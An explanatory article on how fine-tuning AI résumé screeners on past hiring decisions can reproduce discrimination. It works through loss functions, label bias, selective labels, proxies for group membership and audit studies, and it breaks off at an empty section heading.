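# How fine-tuning on past hiring decisions can carry discrimination into AI résumé screening, and how audits find it

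## How language models are trained to screen job applicants

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. Employers use such tools because popular jobs draw more applications than recruiters can read. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper that proposes one, mentions companies with tens of thousands of résumés to get through. Older tools mostly compared keywords in the résumé with those in the job description. Newer ones often contain a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word.

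A model with only this training is called a pre-trained model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and conform to their norms, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in public chatbots. An employer or software vendor can use this model unchanged or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a single task. In hiring, the examples are typically past applications, each labeled with its result, such as "advanced" or "rejected". Fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce these labels. If recruiters habitually passed over qualified applicants from some group, the labels reflect that bias, and the model can learn it along with the other patterns in the labels. How much the bias affects the tool's results depends partly on the tool's design and on which records its developers used to train it.

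### From application to shortlist

A parser first turns each application into text under standard headings such as skills, experience and education. Some vendors also delete identifying details at this point. The parser at Eightfold, a hiring software company, removes the name, location and phone number, according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a paper written entirely by Eightfold staff. The masked résumé then goes to the scoring model with the job description.

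Scoring every résumé on file in detail would be too expensive, so many tools first narrow the pool with a cheaper method and then score the remaining candidates in detail. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example from the firms BroutonLab and Curately. Their tool filters candidates by location and recency, then picks about 150 per vacancy by text similarity. It grades each of them on eight points, including job title, seniority and how recently the person used the required skills. A recruiter typically reviews about 50 of the 150.

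The cut-off can be a fixed score, a quota, or the place in the list where the recruiter stops reading. It matters for fairness because a small difference in score can decide whether a person ever looks at an application. Suppose a tool imposes a slight demographic penalty, meaning a lower score tied to group membership when job-related qualifications are equal. The penalty can screen out an applicant who would otherwise have landed just above the cut-off, but it doesn't change the outcome for applicants far above or below it.

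Tools also differ in the form of their output, which affects who gets through. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared single scores, scoring rubrics, head-to-head comparisons and rankings of four candidates, with the four presented in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to be selected when it came last, and less likely the nearer it was to the top. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, cite earlier work on recommendation in general that found the opposite bias, toward items early in the list. The direction of the bias can therefore vary, but a ranking can depend on an irrelevant detail such as the order of the résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* also found that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation, so testing scores alone can miss or exaggerate the effect on the applicant.

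### Four designs

The simplest way to build a screener is to write a prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen general models to act as an HR hiring manager and answer, with one word, yes or no, whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Anzenberg and colleagues used a longer prompt with six criteria, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction in capitals not to judge candidates on race, gender and other protected attributes. Neither prompt draws on an employer's files, so if the answers favour one group, the cause lies in the model's earlier training or in the wording of the prompt. Prompts that contain examples are a partial exception. *AutoScreen-FW* gives the model sample résumés as reference points, and an employer that chose the samples from its own past hires would bring in its hiring history without changing the model's weights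 (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts).

Another design matches texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool computes one for the job and one for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job's. A tool that uses an off-the-shelf embedding model also learns nothing from the employer. But developers often train the embedding model to place accepted résumés closer to their jobs than rejected ones. *ConFit* (2024) did this with 6,751 training labels from a recruiting company, Intellipro Group, each showing whether a candidate was accepted or rejected for an interview for a given job. Its successor, *ConFit v2* (2025), used the same kind of labels.

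A developer can also freeze the language model, which means leaving its weights alone, and train only a small scoring layer on top. The layer takes the embeddings as input. Chekin and colleagues combine the job's embedding E(j) and the résumé's embedding E(r) as follows:

φ(j, r) = [ E(j) ; E(r) ; |E(j) − E(r)| ; E(j) ⊙ E(r) ]

The last two blocks hold the number-by-number differences and products of the two lists. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so the scoring layer receives 4,096 and learns which combinations go with a favourable label. The layer can use any trace of gender or ethnicity already in the embeddings, but training it does not change what the frozen model extracts from the text.

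Fine-tuning the model's own weights removes that limit. When Chekin and colleagues trained the embedding model as well as the scoring layers, agreement with the labels on unseen vacancies rose from 0.669 to 0.849 (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). Other parts of the training also changed, so the gain can't all be attributed to fine-tuning the weights.

Du and Liu set out a recipe for fine-tuning in full. Their raw material is a table of historical matches, in which each row holds a job, a résumé and a label of 1 for a match or 0 for none. For every match they build a prompt that contains the job, the matched résumé and several résumés sampled at random from the job's non-matches, each under an arbitrary ID. The model assigns a probability to each ID. If ŷ is the matched résumé's share of that probability, the training loss for the example is

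L = −log ŷ

A share of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a share of 0.8 a loss of about 0.22. After each batch of examples, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Over many examples, the model learns to favor whatever distinguishes the résumés that won in the records. The formula does not account for whether those résumés deserved to win. In a simpler variant, the developer shows the model one résumé at a time and trains it to output "yes" or "no".

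Du and Liu, like Chekin and colleagues, save computing power with a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning here, since the added weights change how the model internally processes a résumé.

*ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ranks a batch of résumés and is trained with a reward that grows as the accepted candidate moves up the list. Before this stage, the researchers trained the model to imitate rankings by a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept only the rankings that put the accepted candidate first, so past hiring decisions shaped this stage too. An open model with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 60.83 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 48.97 for the same model with a prompt alone and 57.43 for GPT-5. That measure treats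 the candidate whom the employer accepted as the right answer, so a higher score means closer agreement with past employers. This agreement is a reason to buy the tool, but it also means the tool can repeat any discrimination in those employers' decisions.

Of the four designs, plain prompting uses no employer records, and embedding matchers use them only if someone has trained the matchers on them. Scoring layers and fine-tuned models always learn from labels, but the labels need not come from an employer.

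### Which records serve as labels

An employer's files contain several kinds of data that could serve as the label. The most plentiful is the result of the first screening, advanced or rejected. Fewer applicants have an interview on record, and even fewer have an offer or a hire. Some employers keep recruiters' scores, and there may be performance ratings for people who got the job. A developer can also ignore rejected applicants and treat the résumés of current staff as positive examples. These options reflect different judgments, often made by different people, and the choice among them affects what a model can learn about merit.

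Vendors have disclosed little about what they use, though Eightfold has been more direct than the others. In a company article, *General-purpose LLMs fall short in fair, accurate hiring*, chief technology officer Varun Kacholia writes that Eightfold's Match Score model trains on real outcomes, including "which candidates got interviews, offers, or hires". The article describes Match Score as fine-tuned, and an editor's note adds that it includes a custom language model. Kacholia does not specify whether the hiring outcomes changed that language model's weights or trained a separate scorer around it. In the company's research paper, Anzenberg and colleagues describe the method as supervised learning on hiring data and state that the model never received applicants' declared race or gender. These are Eightfold's own claims about its product, made in publications that argue for buying it.

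LinkedIn's engineers have published details of two systems, neither of which learns directly from employers' decisions. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter embedding model fine-tuned on 4.5 million examples labelled by whether a member applied to a job. Those labels record job seekers' choices, which may have their own patterns. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a model trained to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a profile supports a qualification, such as a nursing licence. Later systems use these answers, but the paper does not evaluate those systems' decisions.

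By the vendor's account, the training labels at BroutonLab and Curately come from a separate OpenAI language model, which graded 168,772 pairs of vacancies and résumés. The vendor's staff revised the model's instructions when recruiters objected to particular grades, so the labels reflect recruiters' preferences through those revisions but don't include hiring outcomes.

Yu and colleagues, several of whom work at Intellipro, provide the clearest published case of fine-tuning a language model's weights on accept and reject decisions. They call the labels sparse, noisy and subjective. Fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs of résumé and job have a label, since most people apply to only a few jobs. When they inspected the examples that were hardest for their model, they often saw unlabelled résumés that looked stronger than the accepted one. However, they tested on stored data and did not study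 a tool in use. Eightfold describes a product in use but does not fully explain how it was trained. None of these sources fully documents a commercial language model whose own weights were adjusted using hiring outcomes, though Eightfold comes close.

### What human recruiters' decisions look like

Discrimination is hard to detect from such records alone because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Economists get around this by inventing applicants. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively white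 name to one résumé and a distinctively Black name to the other. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked that people in Chicago associated them with the intended race.

Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, or about 50% more callbacks. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the increase for Black names could be due to chance. A model trained on decisions like these could learn to score Black applicants lower and also to give them less credit for the same qualifications.

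The researchers acknowledge that their experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. They also acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the names or associated them with a race. The experiment is now more than twenty years old.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version of the experiment online. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, one with a Black name and one with a white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact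 rate for Black names. This is proportionally much smaller than the earlier result, partly because these employers contacted far more applicants overall.

When training a model, the variation between companies matters more than the average gap. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. They found no significant average gender gap, but some companies favoured men and others women. A model may therefore learn a strong penalty or almost none, depending on which employer's records it is trained on, and a vendor that pools data from many clients will get some mixture. The racial gaps also varied little with the outside software behind the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubted that screening algorithms explained the differences between companies.

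### Measuring unequal selection, and the two legal theories

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. When Anzenberg and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a prompt, 76.6% of Asian candidates, the most selected group, scored above the cut-off, compared with 59.3% of Native American or Alaska Native candidates, whose impact ratio was therefore 0.774. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Lawyers call a disparity adverse impact when its size and statistical significance are great enough to raise concern under employment law.

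US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who contacts fewer applicants with Black names commits it whether the motive is dislike or a belief about average productivity. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group, and an employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it. Kline and colleagues illustrate each kind with a lawsuit brought in 2019 or 2020 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. In one, the EEOC alleged that a retail chain had told a man it did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, it challenged a trucking company's physical test that allegedly screened out women. A screening tool that lowers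 a score because of a name resembles the retail case, while one that marks down a certain college or club for every applicant looks more like the physical test.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. In December, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Rescinding the guidelines does not end liability for disparate impact, which rests on Title VII itself, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) noted in July.

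## What the training labels record

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines more than three years of applications to a Fortune 500 company. Each of the nearly 49,000 applicants in its training data had an interview decision on file, but only 296 had a job performance rating. Other employers probably have a similar imbalance, so a developer who needs thousands of labels will tend to use decisions, and the finished model will then predict decisions rather than job performance.

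### What the loss function rewards

Take the simple variant of fine-tuning in which the model reads one résumé at a time and answers "yes" or "no". Let y be 1 if a recruiter advanced the applicant and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For an applicant who advanced, only the first term counts, and the loss shrinks as p rises toward 1. For a rejected applicant, only the second term counts, and the loss shrinks as p falls toward 0.

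Now take a set of applicants whose résumés look alike to the model. Recruiters will have advanced some of them and rejected others. If q is the share they advanced, the average loss over the set is

−[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

which is lowest when p equals q. With q = 0.28, the average loss is 0.593 if the model answers 0.28 and 0.624 if it answers 0.40. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the general rule that a forecaster minimizes expected cross-entropy only by predicting the true probabilities. Here the true probability is P(advanced | résumé), the chance that the recruiters in the records would have advanced someone with this résumé. An applicant's ability to do the job affects the score only as far as the recruiters could judge it and acted on their judgment.

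The recruiters Li and colleagues studied don't seem to have judged applicants' quality well. The researchers trained a model to predict these recruiters' interview decisions, and it ranked a random interviewed applicant above a random rejected one 77% of the time. But among interviewed applicants, those with higher scores were no more likely to be hired. Among 180 hires with performance ratings, those with higher scores were less likely to get the top rating. This group is small and far from random, but its ratings give no sign that imitating the recruiters would have found better workers.

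No real model reaches the minimum loss exactly. Let ε be the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses both the recorded features and the group. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that the average gap within groups between the model's scores and the actual label rates is at most 4√(ε/κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. It also proves that as ε shrinks, the model's average scores must differ between groups by nearly as much as the labels do. So if the labels are biased, a better fit carries more of the bias into the scores.

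*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) notes that the predicted probabilities of recent neural networks trained with cross-entropy often match observed rates well, though some training methods break the match. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for squared loss and all but a few network sizes, the network with the lowest loss matches the outcome rate in every large enough group that a network of a given size could pick out from the data. The proof does not cover the algorithms developers use to train networks, but it suggests that a model could match a group's label rate even if no field in the data names the group.

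### From biased labels to a biased shortlist

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and each résumé in A has a counterpart in B with the same skills and experience. Recruiters advance 400 people from A and 280 from B. If 40% is the right rate, then 120 people in group B who should have advanced are labeled "rejected". *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses a simple formal model of this labeling error, with résumé scores from a biased hiring manager as an example. The model starts with correct labels and flips each positive label in the disadvantaged group to negative with probability v. In the example of groups A and B, v is 120/400, or 0.3.

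A model that cannot tell the groups apart can use only the qualifications. Its scores average 0.34 in both groups, and any cut-off gives an impact ratio of about 1. If the model can tell the groups apart, it gets a lower loss by using the difference between them. If nothing else in the résumés helped to predict the decision, predicting 0.34 for everyone would give an average loss of 0.641, and predicting 0.40 for A and 0.28 for B would give 0.633. The improvement is only a little over 1%, but it is present in every batch of training examples, so training keeps pushing the model toward using the difference. The ratio of the average scores is then 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths mark. The model can tell the groups apart even without names, as the next section explains.

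The impact ratio of the shortlist also depends on how predictable the recruiters were. If they applied a consistent rule, such as a points system with a higher pass mark for group B, the model can learn both pass marks and pick the same 400 people from A and 280 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If they instead chose at random within each group, every applicant in A scores 0.40 and every applicant in B scores 0.28, so a tool that shortlists the top 680 takes all of them from A, and the impact ratio is zero. Real recruiters fall somewhere in between. A tool with a cut-off can therefore treat group B worse than the recruiters did, even though its scores match their record.

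Training the model to rank hired candidates above rejected ones does not avoid the problem. Take two equally qualified candidates, A and B, one from each group. The chance that recruiters advance A and reject B is 0.40 × 0.72 = 0.288, and the chance of the reverse is 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168. Among pairs where recruiters advanced only one candidate, a model that always ranks A first is right 63% of the time, so training favors that order. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* shows that, in general, the best way to rank positive cases above negative ones is to sort by the probability of a positive label, or by any score that rises with it. The loss that Du and Liu use, with one match among several sampled non-matches, leads to the same order. For a list containing only this pair, it would train the model to give A's résumé 63% of the probability.

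### Label bias and selective labels

A developer could try to avoid this problem by predicting job performance instead, but an employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses both problems. Label bias means that the recorded label depends on group membership when the quality it stands for does not, as with the 120 wrongly rejected people above. Selective labels, such as these performance ratings, exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through.

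*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains how this changes what a model learns. X stands for the recorded features, Y for the outcome, and D = 1 for a decision that lets the person through. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance that someone with this record would do well. Training on the available labels gives P(Y | X, D = 1), the same chance among people with this record whom a human had already picked. The humans usually had reasons for their picks, so the two probabilities can differ.

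Label bias against a group lowers the group's scores. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that selective labels can instead raise a group's scores when the people who made the selection were prejudiced against it.

### Rambachan and Roth's model

Their main example is police searches, but they extend the model to hiring, where it needs these symbols:

- X is what the data contain about an applicant, such as education and experience.
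- U is what the recruiter noticed but nobody recorded, such as how the applicant came across in conversation.
- R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else.
- Y is 1 if the applicant would perform well in the job and 0 if not.
- c is the bar, the lowest chance of good performance that the recruiter will accept.
- τ is the recruiter's bias, an addition to the bar for the disadvantaged group.
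- S is 1 if the recruiter hires the applicant.

The recruiter hires whenever

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

The left side is the applicant's chance of performing well given everything the recruiter knows. The model assumes the recruiter estimates this chance correctly, so the bias comes only from the higher threshold.

A small example shows what follows. Take applicants with identical résumés, and let a third of them make a good impression in conversation, a third a fair one and a third a poor one. Their chances of performing well are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, whichever group they belong to. The bar is 0.5, and τ is 0.2. From group A the recruiter hires everyone who made a good or fair impression. From group B, where the bar is 0.7, the recruiter hires only those who made a good one. The impressions never reach the data, so a model can give only one score per group. The score depends on what the developer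 asks it to predict:

| Label | Training examples | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired or not (S) | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Hired and performed well (Y × S) | All applicants | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Performed well (Y) | Hired applicants only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| True chance of performing well | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rambachan and Roth prove the general pattern behind each row. When the label is the hiring decision itself, more bias in the recruiter leads to lower, or at best unchanged, scores for the disadvantaged group (Theorem 2). The same holds when the developer keeps all applicants in the data and counts everyone not hired as a failure (Theorem 3), because filling in the missing values this way records each biased rejection as a failure.

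When the label is performance and the training data contain only the people hired, more bias means higher scores for the disadvantaged group, or at worst unchanged ones (Theorem 1, with a corollary for hiring). Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The proof is short. Let μ be the average chance of performing well among people with a given record, and let U* be the amount by which the recruiter's private information raises or lowers that chance for one person. The model learns

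E[Y | X, R, S = 1] = μ + E[ U* | U* ≥ c + τR − μ ]

Raising τ raises the threshold that U* must exceed in the disadvantaged group, group B, and the average U* of people above a threshold cannot fall when the threshold rises. To be hired, the group B employees in the records had to be better than their résumés suggested, so the model learns that people with such résumés do well.

The theorem compares more biased recruiters with less biased ones, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the resulting scores are fair. In the example, group B's score of 0.80 is further from the truth than group A's 0.70, but the error favors group B, the group the recruiter had held back.

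They also ran a simulation on New York police records of stops and searches from 2008 to 2013. They selectively removed searches to imitate different degrees of bias, then trained a model on the remaining data, and all three patterns appeared. They generated the biased decisions with the same kind of rule that the theorems assume, so the simulation illustrates the mathematics on realistic data but is not evidence that police or recruiters behave this way.

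### When the reversal fails

Theorem 1 requires an unbiased measure of performance. In the example, 80% of the hires from group B perform well, against 70% of those from group A. If supervisors wrongly give poor ratings to one in eight of B's good performers, B's recorded rate falls to 70%, the same as A's. If they do this to one in four, the rate falls to 60%, and the model penalizes group B. Rambachan and Roth rule out such label bias by assumption but acknowledge that it is often a serious concern. Li and colleagues likewise point out that performance evaluations depend on managers' discretion, as hiring does. Training a model on ratings instead of hiring decisions may therefore only replace recruiters' bias with supervisors' bias.

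The reversal also depends on the data lacking information that the recruiter had. If the data included the impressions, the model would learn that 80% of hires who made a good impression performed well in both groups. Its scores for these people would be correct and equal, so there would be no reversal among them. But the recruiter hired nobody from group B who made a fair impression, so the model would have no examples of such people. It might score them like people in group A who made the same impression, which would be correct here, or extrapolate from other members of group B, which might not be. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this gap exists even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. The standard statistical corrections assume that every kind of person had some chance of selection, but people whom recruiters always reject had none.

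A recruiter with a taste for discrimination judges everyone accurately but demands more of one group. Rambachan and Roth allow that this could come from preferences, costs or misperceptions, but warn that other kinds of discrimination may lead to different results. Suppose instead that the recruiter applies the same bar to everyone, a 0.5 chance of performing well, but cannot tell applicants from group B apart, so each seems to have a 0.6 chance. The recruiter hires them all, and 60% do well, compared with 70% of the more carefully chosen hires from group A. A model trained on these records would score group B lower, although the groups are equally able. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) also warns that selective labels in hiring can lead a model to understate women's performance relative to that of men with the same recorded characteristics.

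This result depends on selective labels. If an employer gave every applicant the same fair work test and used the results as labels, a model would learn the true 0.60 for both groups, whatever the recruiters had done. The result also requires that the model's inputs include or reveal each applicant's group. Rambachan and Roth show that if the developer withholds group membership and the other features do not reveal it, more bias can move the difference between the groups' average scores in either direction.

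Li and colleagues provide the closest check on real hiring data. They trained a standard statistical model, a form of logistic regression, to predict who would be hired, using only people the company had interviewed. They did not use the interview decision as the label or count people without an interview as failures, because both confuse the recruiter's decision with its quality. A reversal could occur under this design, but the model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% under the recruiters to 4.2%. It would have raised the share of women from 34% to 41%.

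The result does not contradict Theorem 1, because at least one of the theorem's conditions seems to have been missing. These recruiters never met applicants and saw little that the data left out. The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. Applicants who passed the strict screeners did no better in interviews than those who passed the lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not picking up hidden signs of quality. The label was also a hiring decision by other employees, which could carry its own bias. The tools discussed here usually screen from résumés alone, so Theorem 1 probably offers little protection when a developer trains one on the outcomes of applicants whom earlier résumé screeners let through.

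The same data show that the blind spot affects who gets selected. Li and colleagues built another model with the same kind of label, but it gave a scoring bonus to applicants who differed from those already in the records, so that the company would learn about them. This model would have raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%. The researchers estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the people this model selected, compared with 32% for the standard model and 10% for the recruiters. The figures for the two models are partly extrapolated, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed.

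### Can a model improve on the decisions it learned from?

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a field experiment in which a model did better than the recruiters. The model learned from job offers and treated applicants without offers as failures, so by Theorem 3 it should have inherited the recruiters' bias.

A large company trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications for a software engineering job. The label was 1 if the applicant got an offer and 0 otherwise, so applicants who were never interviewed also got a 0. The model used older statistical methods, rather than a language model, to weigh schools, employers, skills and the words in the résumé. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, went straight to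 an interview, while the other half went through human screening as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The screeners chose to interview about half of the applicants left to them. In the other group, automatic interviews raised that share by about 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. Cowgill compared the two groups to estimate what happened to people whom the model picked but a screener would have rejected. About 37% of them passed the interviews and got an offer. They were 14% more likely to do so than candidates whom both the model and the screeners favored, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who took the job were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. Cowgill reports that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women,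 racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

Cowgill's explanation is that human decisions are noisy as well as biased. Someone whom the usual bias would exclude sometimes gets an interview because of a recruiter's mood or because of which recruiter happens to open the file. Each of these interviews works like a small experiment, and its result goes into the records.

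In Cowgill's formal version, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. The overlooked type passes interviews with probability p₁ and the favored type with a lower probability, p₀. Because of bias, the recruiter picks the overlooked type only a fraction q of the time, where q is less than one half. A candidate's label is 1 only if the recruiter picks them and they pass the interview, so the model learns a score of q × p₁ for the overlooked type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the favored one. It then always picks the type with the higher score.

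If p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.25, the result depends on how often the recruiter picks the overlooked type, who is the better candidate. At 40% of the time, the better candidate scores 0.20 and the other scores 0.15, so the model always picks the better candidate. At 20%, the scores are 0.10 and 0.20, and the model never does. That is worse than the recruiter's own record, because the recruiter at least happened to choose well 20% of the time. The model picks the better candidate only when the recruiter's rate of doing so, q, is above p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one third here.

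This is compatible with Theorem 3. Even in the favorable case, the model rates the overlooked type only a third higher than the favored one, although the overlooked type is twice as likely to pass. Cowgill proves that this understatement disappears only if recruiters pick at random. The experiment compared the model with the company's recruiters, and a model can inherit some of their bias and still improve on them.

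The formula also implies that noise can help a group only if its members clearly outperform the others when they get the chance. If the two types are equally good, the tipping point is one half, which a biased recruiter by definition never reaches. So in the example of 1,000 applicants from each group, no amount of noise would stop the model from preferring group A. Even a group that clearly outperforms may not benefit if the interviewers are biased too. Extending the analysis, Cowgill finds that once interviewers undervalue a group's results strongly enough, the model can only entrench the bias, however noisy the recruiters are.

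The experiment is good evidence that this company's model found strong candidates whom its screeners missed. The evidence that this happened because of noise in the screeners' decisions is weaker. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but judged inconsistently. However, the March 2020 draft gives no figures for this, and its section on the role of noise is blank.

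If the theory is right, a model trained on past hiring decisions will match them less often when they are noisy than when they are consistent, because nobody can predict noise. Cowgill proves that a model's measured accuracy looks poor on the records with the most room for improvement. A vendor that judges its models by how often they agree with past employers, as Yu and colleagues did with *ConFit v3*, would get its best results on consistent decisions, including consistently biased ones.

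## How a model infers group membership from résumés without names

Deleting names, pronouns and photographs from résumés removes the most obvious signs of group membership, but a model can often infer the group from what is left. Features that help predict group membership, such as a college, a club or a choice of words, are called proxies. A model can learn to use proxies without being programmed to look for them. If recruiters advanced one group less often than equally qualified people from another, text that is more common in the first group also predicts rejection, so using it lowers the training loss.

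### One marker, then two

In the earlier example, recruiters advanced 40% of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 28% of the 1,000 equally qualified applicants from group B. Suppose that membership of a certain student society appears on 80% of group B's résumés and 10% of group A's. Membership is irrelevant to the job, and recruiters ignored it within each group. The model's input includes society membership but not group.

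Of the 900 résumés with the marker, 800 come from B and 100 from A. Recruiters advanced 224 of those from B and 40 of those from A, or 29.3% overall. Of the 1,100 résumés without the marker, 900 come from A and 200 from B, and recruiters advanced 416, or 37.8%. Predicting these two rates minimizes the loss, lowering the average from 0.641, for a model that predicts 0.34 for everyone, to 0.637. Knowing the group itself would lower it by about twice as much.

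Group A's scores now average 37.0% and group B's 31.0%, so a gap of 12 points in the labels has become a gap of 5.9 points in the scores. It shrinks partly because the marker is an imperfect sign of the group. Of the people who have it, 88.9% belong to B, but so do 18.2% of those who don't, and the two scores therefore differ by only 70.7% of the 12 points. It shrinks further because some of B lack the marker and some of A have it, so the groups' marker rates differ by 70 points instead of 100. Multiplying 0.707 by 0.70 gives 0.495, which is the squared correlation r² between marker and group:

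gap in average scores = r² × gap in labels

The formula holds for any yes-or-no marker that is related to the decision only through the group. The penalty falls on people who have the marker, so the 200 people in B without it score as well as most of A, while the 100 people in A who have it lose points along with the rest of B.

Real résumés contain many such markers. If a second marker is as common in each group as the first and, within each group, unrelated to it, the model keeps 67% of the gap, or 8.1 points. With more markers, the model infers the group more accurately and the gap in scores approaches the full 12 points. Deleting one marker therefore helps less than it seems to if others remain.

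### Why a cut-off can enlarge a small gap

With only the first marker, a tool that advances everyone who scores above 33% selects all the applicants without the marker and none of those with it. It therefore selects 90% of A and 20% of B, an impact ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the recruiters. The average gap in scores between A and B is only half the gap in the labels, but the tool's selections are far more unequal than the recruiters' because applicants with the marker score 8.5 points lower and the cut-off rejects all of them.

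The example is extreme because everyone is equally qualified, so scores differ only because of the marker. Suppose instead that qualifications raise or lower each score by up to 20 points, with every amount equally likely. A cut-off at 40% then advances 42% of A and 28% of B, a ratio of 0.65. The more widely qualifications vary, the fewer applicants are close enough to the cut-off for the marker to change their outcome.

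### How much real résumés reveal

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how well a model can detect gender in cleaned résumés. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US information technology firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different careers, which would make the task too easy, so the researchers matched each man with a woman who had the same level of degree and field of study and similar experience and skills, leaving 348,000 résumés. They trained classifiers to predict gender and measured how often each one rated a random woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

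A simple model that weighs individual words scored 0.85 at predicting gender from the full text of the résumés. Its score fell to 0.78 after the researchers deleted names, email addresses and links, and to 0.75 after they also deleted hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress". They then fine-tuned BigBird, a more capable language model built for long documents, on the same stripped text. It scored 0.82, nearly as high as the simple model had on the full text, and 0.80 among people who had applied for the same job.

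Some of the words that indicate gender are unsurprising, such as "forklift" and "scout" for men and "ballet" and "receptionist" for women. Few people would think of deleting others, such as "aggressively" for men and "collaboratively" and "carefully" for women.

Software that helps applicants write their résumés can create new proxies. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, combined each with 40 names, and had language models write a résumé for every combination. They removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple classifier could still predict whether the writing model had received a man's or a woman's name. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with 50%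 for guessing.

Much of the gender signal came from the German words for "specialist". All three models used the neutral *Fachkraft* more often under women's names, while GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the cleaning had merged into one form, more often under men's names. The profiles were identical, so the difference did not reflect qualifications. The same test did barely better than chance at separating résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German names. How much a cleaned résumé reveals depends on the group, the language and the model that wrote it.

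### What biased labels add
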